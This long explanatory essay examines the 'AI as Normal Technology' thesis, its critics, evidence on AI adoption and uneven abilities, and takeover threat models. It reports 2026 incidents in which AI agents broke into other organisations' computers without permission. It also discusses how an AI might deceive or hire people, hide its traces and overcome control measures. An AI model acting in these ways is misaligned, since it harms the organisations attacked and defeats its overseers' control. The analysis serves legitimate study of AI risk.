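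They then list harms that fall short of catastrophe but affect whole societies: entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in some occupations, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance, and the decline of the free press. If AI is normal technology, they write, these become "far more important than the catastrophic ones". They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, since it brought crowded cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation. They compare their list to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk but doubt that such harms would end in an existential catastrophe. They also attribute the harms more to the ordinary course of capitalism than to attackers.

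"AI as Normal Technology" gives a new argument for ranking existential AI risk below present harms, but that ranking follows only if the reader accepts the rest of the essay.

Their policy aim is resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working. Most of what they propose would help whoever is right about AI:

- protecting the press and fair labor markets;
- funding research on risks, and building technical expertise in government;
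- requiring developers to disclose what they are doing and report failures, and protecting whistleblowers;
- helping defenders, such as software companies that look for their own security flaws, to use AI.

Other measures would help only if AI is a normal technology. Releasing powerful models openly, for instance, prevents a few companies from dominating, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously go ahead with such measures and be ready to change course. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few licensed organizations, which they think would be nearly impossible to enforce. This restriction would also leave many applications dependent on one model, so a single flaw could be exploited in all of them.

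### From *AI Snake Oil* to the 2025 guide

The essay looks like a change of subject for its authors. Their September 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, criticized dubious and harmful AI applications. The book dealt with software that doesn't work, while the essay considers what happens when software works very well. When they renamed their newsletter in September 2025, they described the change as a move from present and near-term effects to the medium-term future. But the reviewer in Jotwell found an early form of the essay's argument about timelines in the book's fifth chapter, which is some evidence that they didn't invent it after the models improved.

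The guide mostly explains what the thesis does not claim. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't mean "nothing to see here", and they point to surprises such as people developing delusions in conversation with flattering chatbots. They don't predict that capabilities will hit a wall, and they ask not to be taken for AI skeptics. They also separate their economic argument from their safety argument. The first is that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The second is that people can control AI without solving alignment, which they say doesn't "even seem particularly hard". A reader can accept one argument and reject the other, and they note that the economic one has been more popular, especially with people who run AI strategy in companies.

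The word "normal" still caused trouble. The journalist Derek Thompson restated it as a list of precedents: speculative bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and a chaotic period before safety rules catch up. His list usefully corrects anyone who hears the word as reassurance. A writer in Prospect sympathized with the argument but worried about the label. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035, but objects that the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

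### Objections from the AI Futures Project

Also in April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Scott Alexander in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years. That summer the group answered Narayanan and Kapoor with six objections in a long post, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they thought Alexander had mostly talked past them, but the guide addresses some of his points and the original essay answers others.

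One objection to the idea of speed limits is that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so twenty years of work on self-driving cars may show only that current AI needs too much data, and later systems may need less than people do. This comparison slightly overstates how efficiently teenagers learn, since they have already had sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. Faster learning also wouldn't remove every limit, since a drug trial would still have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

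The AI Futures Project also defends the word "superintelligence". It argues that large differences in intelligence can be clear even when close cases can't be ranked, just as a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than a man or a long thin snake, though nobody can say which of those two is bigger. Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, even if no one can rank him against Einstein. The group also sees no reason why human performance should be near the ceiling. Forecasting improved when Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters, and again when websites began combining many people's estimates, so anyone who had declared a limit before either advance would have been wrong.

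Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never placed the limit at unaided human biology. They compare AI with people who use tools, including AI, so both sides improve as AI does. They add that forecasting is unlike chess, where enormous amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage. Their answer is coherent, but it works only while the person still contributes something. They concede that in chess a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, and they give little evidence about how many other tasks will become like chess.

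The two sides agree about control more than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project thinks that monitoring and restricted access will work on systems of roughly human ability and will buy time, but it expects them to fail on more capable systems. It says that good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency that expects to face Mossad also checks whether its own employees are spies, and that alignment is the equivalent check for AI. The remaining disagreement about control comes from the older one about how capable AI will become, and does not depend on the merits of circuit breakers.

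The objection to "speculative risk" is stronger. On Metaculus, the lower quartile of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 was 16% and the upper quartile 40%, so nuclear war has no agreed probability either. In March 2020 many sensible people thought predictions of a worldwide coronavirus pandemic rested on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project adds that some of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor rank first, such as the erosion of social trust, are uncertain in the same way, which seems right. If a lack of firm probabilities lowers the priority of misalignment, it should also lower the priority of lost trust. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply with their point that governments owe people good reasons before restricting them, but that argument is about restrictions and would not show which harm is larger.

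The AI Futures Project also criticizes the two for refusing to look beyond a first period of advanced AI. The two had compared themselves to people at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for industry but could not have predicted computers. The group responds that earlier generations could have cheaply reduced some later problems, such as public debt and antibiotic resistance. Building resilience partly answers this objection, since it would also help later generations, but it would help less if the later danger were a system that could overcome such defenses.

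### Whether the fastest adopters set the pace

The remaining objection is to the premise that AI diffuses slowly. The AI Futures Project says that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, but that the most aggressive users will determine what happens. Doctors began using AI without waiting for their hospitals to buy specialized tools, such as those for sepsis. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Elon Musk's company released an untested update of its chatbot Grok to millions of people, and the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". That release counts against the claim that systems must prove reliable before people trust them widely.

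Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool, or trying it, does not count as diffusion. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two figures for doctors are so far apart that the surveys must have asked different people or different questions. Much of the use the AMA counted was transcribing dictated notes.

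For most of the economy this is a dispute about degree. It becomes much more serious for three users that the AI Futures Project singles out: governments, armed forces and, above all, the AI companies. The argument about companies runs like this:

1. A company builds a model that is good at AI research.
2. Its staff use the model at once. They are expert users, and no regulator has to approve it.
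3. The model helps them build a better one sooner, and the cycle repeats.
4. When the company has a superintelligent system, it uses the system to overcome the obstacles outside, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

Hospitals, factories and law firms do not have to change anything until the last step, so the forty years factories took to reorganize around electricity are a poor guide to how fast the first three steps could go.

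Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the last step, that self-improvement leads to superintelligence. They think the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, so a better technical design can't remove them. They also think the field is nowhere near full self-improvement and may be unusually bad at finding new research directions. In a footnote they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved.

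The reply is a good answer to the claim that a company could transform the economy from inside its own data center, but a weaker one to concerns about danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say risks arise when someone deploys AI, but a company that lets agents write its code and run its experiments has deployed them, with access to some of the most sensitive computers in the industry. Elsewhere, they expect AI to be proven reliable gradually, on small tasks before important ones. Inside an AI company, that process may take weeks, with the developer acting as its own customer under commercial pressure. If a system escaped control there, slow adoption elsewhere would not delay any harm.

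The essay sets military AI aside as a subject that needs its own analysis, which leaves another gap in its argument. The AI Futures Project points out that the Pentagon had just signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A government that depends on those companies for weapons may hesitate to regulate their civilian products, so the exclusion also affects the essay's argument about civilian AI.

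### The joint statement of November 2025

The two camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought them together, drafted a list of what they agreed on. It was published in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed it on behalf of the *AI 2027* side.

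Their agreement depends on defining "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, so that they can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until such systems exist, and that things would not be normal at all if someone built and deployed them within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful, which is the clearest condition either side has given for abandoning its view.

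They made some forecasts together:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI could match or beat expert people on every benchmark in the main companies' technical reports of 2025, and possibly on all three ARC-AGI tests.
- At the end of 2029, it would not surprise any of them if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median year was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, and all three had moved later since April.
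- In early 2029 most people will still have jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

The forecast about benchmarks looks right so far, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 came well within the forecast period. The forecast about science already looks doubtful after that year's results in mathematics, though much depends on how much help still counts as "independently".

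Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose letting current systems control data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They want outside audits, whistleblower protection and more technical skill in government. They also agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI's abilities inside one company would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement on this last point is striking because it concerns events inside a laboratory, before the technology is widely adopted.

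The main remaining dispute is whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need a long feedback loop with the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* argues that automating AI research will probably be enough to produce it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore use the diffusion premise to argue both that existing AI will spread slowly and that more capable AI will arrive slowly. The second claim is a forecast about capability, which a few years of evidence could overturn.

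### What the adoption figures measure

For ordinary people's use of AI, the essay relies on a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. But most people used AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think hours of use are the better measure, which is surely right for effects on productivity. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use can be a poor measure of importance. It gives the examples of a person who spends a few minutes a week on Amazon and an official who could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session.

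ChatGPT's weekly user count is the most quoted adoption figure. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that after the first rush it apparently only doubled in a year, from 100 million to 200 million, and they take this as a sign that growth had slowed. It had, but by the time they wrote, OpenAI was reporting about 700 million. The count includes anyone who sends a message in a given week, whether to plan a birthday party or to run a business, so it measures how many people use ChatGPT but is weak evidence of how much they depend on it.

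Narayanan and Kapoor have a better example in reasoning models. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced these models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. Among paying customers, the share was under 7%, according to a talk with Narayanan reported by O'Reilly. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor report both the low use, which shows how far use can lag behind ability, and the rise, which shows that some barriers are only menu settings that a company can change overnight.

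Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. It originally asked only about use in producing goods or services, and about 4% of firms said yes in autumn 2023 and about 10% two years later. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, so the newer figures are not comparable with the older ones. Under the new wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months of 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. The survey counts a firm as a user if one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, so it overstates how far AI has changed the way firms work. It may also miss employees who use AI without telling anyone.

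Radiology is an example of how AI can be used heavily without replacing workers. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and according to Prospect it employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

Software is the hardest test for the diffusion premise, because programmers adopted AI early. By the end of 2024, AI helped write about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, an estimate based on 30 million contributions in Python alone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much finished software AI-assisted coding produced.

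The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each one adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They also checked that non-AI tools produced no comparable jump. The first generation of AI tools was autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code. The second was agents that write code alongside the developer, and the third was agents that work on a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three at each stage of production.

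| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code and released 30% more software. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, written for MIT's management school, Eastwood explains that independent agents can't publish a release themselves, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases. The 30% comes from the two older generations of tools.

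Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by bottlenecks, since people still have to review, test and launch what the machines write. They estimate how well AI's output can substitute for human effort, and get an elasticity of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what this implies. If X is the amount of code and H the human effort spent on it, output is

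Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%.

They then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. Either the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

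This is good evidence for the diffusion premise where it was most likely to fail. However, the study covers public code and app stores, not the software that companies write for internal use. It also concerns products that need reviewers and customers, whereas a criminal's program doesn't have to pass review and code that an AI company writes for its own experiments doesn't need customers.

AI companies' figures for their own work are the ones relevant to the loop the AI Futures Project fears. In 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Given the table above, these shares give little idea of how much faster either company is moving, because the gain in lines of code is the largest and least meaningful.

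Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If that is accurate, the human steps are shrinking. In the formula, H could then grow along with X, and the ceiling of 26% extra output would disappear. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has an interest in the result. Researchers outside the companies have found less evidence that AI can lead research. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reported two case studies in which agents took on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

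## 2023–2026: uneven abilities as evidence on both sides

AI models have uneven, or "jagged", abilities. They do very well on some tasks and fail on others that people find no harder. The agents in the August 2026 case studies did all the engineering for a research paper, and a person who can do that can usually make a fair attempt at the research too. Skeptics cite this unevenness as a reason to think an AI takeover is remote, while others cite it as a reason to expect danger before AI becomes reliable enough to do most jobs.

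### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that gave jaggedness its name. In 2023, the researchers tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consulting staff. After each consultant did a practice task alone, the researchers randomly gave them no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts.

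About half of the consultants got 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, all about launching a new shoe, such as listing product ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet for this task looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interview notes, and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

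| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: rating of the written argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 also worked about 25% faster. The quality of their work improved by an average of 32%, compared with 40% in the 2023 version of the study. The gain was only 12% to 14% when design students with footwear experience rated just the creativity of the shoe ideas.

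On the brand task, highly trained consultants who used GPT-4 did worse than those who did not. Graders who had not been told the right answer rated the AI users' arguments as more persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong. The consultants who got the introduction did worst, though the difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant.

In *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, compared the limit of a model's abilities to an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. GPT-4, for example, could write good sonnets at the time but could not reliably write a poem of exactly 50 words. Mollick also wrote that it had been hard to find a task that consultants could do and GPT-4 could not. Because the researchers searched for such a gap and built the second task around it, the experiment shows that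 gaps exist and that professionals can make mistakes by relying on the model there, but not how common the gaps are.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a more general measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR now uses about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do many of them against the clock, estimates the time for the rest, and has each model try every task several times. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

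p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, p is the model's chance of success, h is its 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about a day and a half of work. For an 80% chance, METR's figures imply a horizon of only a little over one hour, about a tenth as long.

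Rare failures on very easy tasks account for part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. When METR treated every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon rose to over two hours and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, which narrowed the gap from tenfold to a little over fourfold. The 50% horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out tasks that anyone can find online. Estimates are least certain for the longest tasks, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

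An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a range close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

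The gaps between kinds of work are larger still. METR (2026) reported that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models' vision is poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software and about two minutes on making coffee in the real world. Even within programming, a task's length may not be a good guide to how hard it is for a model. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, and METR does not know why.

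Newer models are uneven too. GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 but often made things up when answering knowledge questions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI has passed human experts on many well-specified tasks with clear ways to check the answer, but that people remain ahead in areas including long-run reliability, real novelty, learning efficiency and physical skill.

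### Engineering without research judgment

The August 2026 case studies tested the difference between doing a well-specified task and deciding what to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

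The agents wrote and ran all the code without help. They also proposed research directions close to the original authors', but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The reviewers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, although one paper got 3 out of 4 for originality.

The logs show that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They had instructions to get AI reviews of their drafts, and across dozens of rounds those reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, and neither kept to the conference's page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

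Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are publicly committed to the view that AI will not automate AI research soon, though their co-authors included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. The scores are low enough that bias alone is unlikely to explain them.

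An earlier study, Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), found weaknesses in the engineering too. It used six AI agents to try to take four research projects from idea to finished paper. Three projects failed while the agents were writing the code or evaluating the results. The fourth paper was accepted at a new conference that required AI systems as first authors, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it met the usual standard for publication. The two studies used different models and methods, but the comparison is consistent with engineering having improved first.

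Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents outperformed human experts at tuning small language models and at training stronger models with help from weaker ones. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this pattern because software could check each step.

### The case for a remote risk

These results support a stronger skeptical argument than the one from failed puzzles. To take power from people, an AI system would have to be good at breaking into computers, winning people over, running physical operations and keeping a long plan going while opponents tried to stop it, all at once. Current models are far weaker at some of these things than at others, and they sometimes fail at things they usually do well. A skeptic can therefore conclude that a takeover is remote, even if a model programs better than any human.

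Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover needs five abilities and that a system has a 90% chance of success with four of them and 5% with the fifth. Its overall chance is about 3%. Improving the four strong abilities to 99% raises the total only to about 5%, because the weakest ability limits it. On this view, record scores in mathematics and programming are weak evidence about the danger. This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor's group has begun to study reliability separately from capability, although Narayanan and Kapoor have since admitted that they underplayed unevenness.

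One weakness of the argument is that a system can get help with what it does badly. An AI that can't make coffee can pay someone to make it, and one that can't handle laboratory equipment might deceive or hire somebody who can. This makes a takeover easier, but it would still be difficult because each helper might notice something strange and report it.

Uneven abilities can also make AI harder to control, because supervisors have to know what a system can do to guard against it. The consultants could not tell when GPT-4 was leading them astray, even though they were judging one recommendation in a field they knew well, from a model that was not trying to deceive them. Their mistakes are also an ordinary present harm, since a client would have got bad advice in a more convincing report. The experiment therefore gives critics a reason to worry about the AI already in offices, but also a reason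 to doubt that human supervision will catch a more dangerous system.

### Why an attacker needs less than a worker

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* used the same unevenness to argue for concern in a July 2026 column with Sarah O'Connor. According to a column in Mint (2026), he thinks AI needs far less ability to be dangerous than to be useful. It becomes a large-scale danger once it has a reasonable chance, perhaps one in two, of completing the software tasks involved in a serious cyberattack. To replace workers, it has to succeed close to 100% of the time on many kinds of task, including those that involve dealing with people and the physical world.

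METR's curve shows how far apart the two thresholds may be. METR thinks some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. At that value, the formula predicts 98% success only on tasks of about a minute, compared with 50% success on 12-hour tasks. The one-minute figure is very rough, because METR says it would need around 300 varied tasks of each length to measure such high success rates. Even so, the two uses clearly call for different levels of ability.

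An attacker also has more choice of tasks than a worker. Trying again does not help with tasks a model always fails, which for GPT-5 were about a third of those near its horizon. A worker has to do whatever the job requires, including those tasks, while a criminal can try a thousand companies and attack the one whose flaw the model can exploit.

If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful, that is a problem for the diffusion premise and for Narayanan and Kapoor's use of adoption rates to track AI's effects. Adoption could stay low while the danger grows, because the failures that stop a hospital from buying a system would not stop a criminal from using it.

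The same low threshold helps defenders. A company can run a model that is sometimes wrong over its own code many times, check which of the reported flaws are real and fix them. But it has to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one.

People still disagree about how dangerous the models are in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests, which they found reassuring. That result casts doubt on whether Mythos was special, but it is not obviously safer for two companies to have such capable models than for one.

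Burn-Murdoch's argument is about attacks, and a cyberattack usually falls far short of an existential catastrophe. The argument matters most for misuse, where a small group might need AI's help with only one difficult step, such as designing a pathogen. People would still have to make and release it, which is work language models do badly. Permanently taking control of the world would require success in many areas, so the skeptics' argument about the weakest ability has more force there.

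### Whether the gaps will close

Both arguments describe the models as they are now. The pseudonymous blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology depends entirely on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until the unevenness disappears. The post is mainly about jobs, but the skeptical case about takeover depends on the same question. If the models' weakest abilities catch up within a few years, those weaknesses protect against takeover only temporarily.

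Steven Pinker, who had rejected the idea of general intelligence in 2022, did so again in a 2026 open letter to Scott Alexander. He wrote that every intelligent system handles some problems well and others badly, and can know only what observation and experiment reveal. He saw no reason to expect a model to become good at politics by becoming excellent at programming.

Alexander replied that the evidence points to a common factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. AI models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. Alexander cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark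 scores. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a similar principle.

In April 2026, Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* tested whether a single number is enough to describe a model's abilities. Across 14 reasoning models, a combined benchmark score accounted for about 98% of the variation in METR's time horizons. From this, Donahue predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had not yet measured. When METR added the model a month later, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, so the result could neither confirm the prediction precisely nor rule out a much longer horizon.

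These results support a common factor less strongly than the high percentages suggest. Newer models generally have more training and more computing power than older ones, so almost any two abilities that improve over time will rise together, even if neither causes the other. A fairer test would check whether, among models released at about the same time, the one that is best at programming is also best at persuasion.

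Even if one common factor accounted for most of the differences between models, every model could still be much worse at seeing than at programming. Alexander answers that relative weakness stops mattering if every ability keeps improving, because AI would eventually pass people even at the things it does worst.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how long visual computer use could take to reach the present level of software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports trends similar to software's in other kinds of work, at very different levels. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, closing that gap would take three to four years. At the rate of one doubling every 89 days that METR measured for software since 2024, it would take about a year and a half. The data outside software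 are poorer, and the trends may not continue.

METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, models would remain much less reliable on long tasks than on short ones, but the tasks they could do reliably would keep getting longer. The skeptical argument holds only if some ability needed for a takeover stops improving, or improves so slowly that people have decades to prepare.

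Pinker's view would gain support if models kept improving wherever a computer can score the answer while their judgment in open-ended work stayed about the same. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those models also write excellent code but get 1 or 2 out of 6 for their papers, the case for separate abilities becomes stronger. Higher marks without special training in research would favor Alexander, as would a rise in horizons for visual tasks after developers trained a model only on text and code.

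Developers could also close a gap by training models directly on the tasks they do badly. theahura suggests paying people to let companies record them at work and adding the recordings to the training data. Closing gaps this way would support Pinker's claim that abilities have to be acquired one at a time, but it would still remove the weaknesses that the skeptical argument about takeover depends on.

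## 2026: how skeptics responded to AI agents that acted outside their limits

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computer systems without permission. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Within days, television interviewers and national politicians were discussing human extinction.

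The warning was old. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, a post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, lists researchers who had left Google, OpenAI or Anthropic over similar fears since 2023. It also cites a 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The incidents were harder for critics to answer because agents had now broken into real companies, whereas researchers had previously studied loss of control mostly in staged laboratory tests.

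### Narayanan and Kapoor's corrections

On 14 September Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on the incidents in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment and expected worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while security professionals mostly saw companies that had skipped basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor think known methods would have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But they don't think 30-year-old security techniques will be enough for more capable agents, and call controlling such agents an unsolved problem.

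They also admit that they had concentrated on what happens after companies deploy a model widely and had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. Here they concede a good part of the AI Futures Project's 2025 objection that AI companies are the first users of their own models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025 they had argued that markets often punish carelessness, as they did with self-driving cars. Unlike a car crash, however, a failed test inside an AI laboratory may never become public. Finally, they admit that they underplayed how uneven models' abilities are, and so underestimated how fast models could improve in a single field such as hacking.

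Narayanan and Kapoor think much of their original argument held up, especially what they call the continuity hypothesis, which is roughly the expectation that warning signs will appear well before serious harm. The agents' behavior became public while they were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces". The public reaction was fierce, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure. They say it remains to be seen whether companies will change, and they treat that as a test of their framework.

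The evidence for continuity is incomplete because nobody can count the incidents that agents successfully hid. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that the next one might come without such a clear warning because future agents could hide their actions better. She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the agents of 2026 were clumsy, but disagrees with them about how long that will last.

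Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They would spend additional money on control before alignment. They regard cyberattacks as the urgent danger because agents can carry them out without human help. They still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and would rather identify particular risks, such as engineered pathogens, and defend against each. Neither alignment nor control would stop a criminal who runs his own model, so they also want stronger defenses outside the AI companies.

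In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk and ranked inequality, discrimination and surveillance above it. In 2026 they described the need to prevent loss-of-control incidents as urgent. This was a real change in their priorities, but they justified it by the damage agents could soon do to computer networks, not by the risk of extinction.

### Critics who blame the companies

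Other critics saw the incidents only as bad management. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that they brought to mind "incompetence and negligence". He thinks it was reasonable for OpenAI to switch off the model's safety controls for the test, as an engineer might cut a car's brake line to see what happens, but he faults the company for running the test in a badly designed environment. He denies that the agents "broke out" and says the thousand or so agents were copies of one program running in parallel, each with its own problem to solve.

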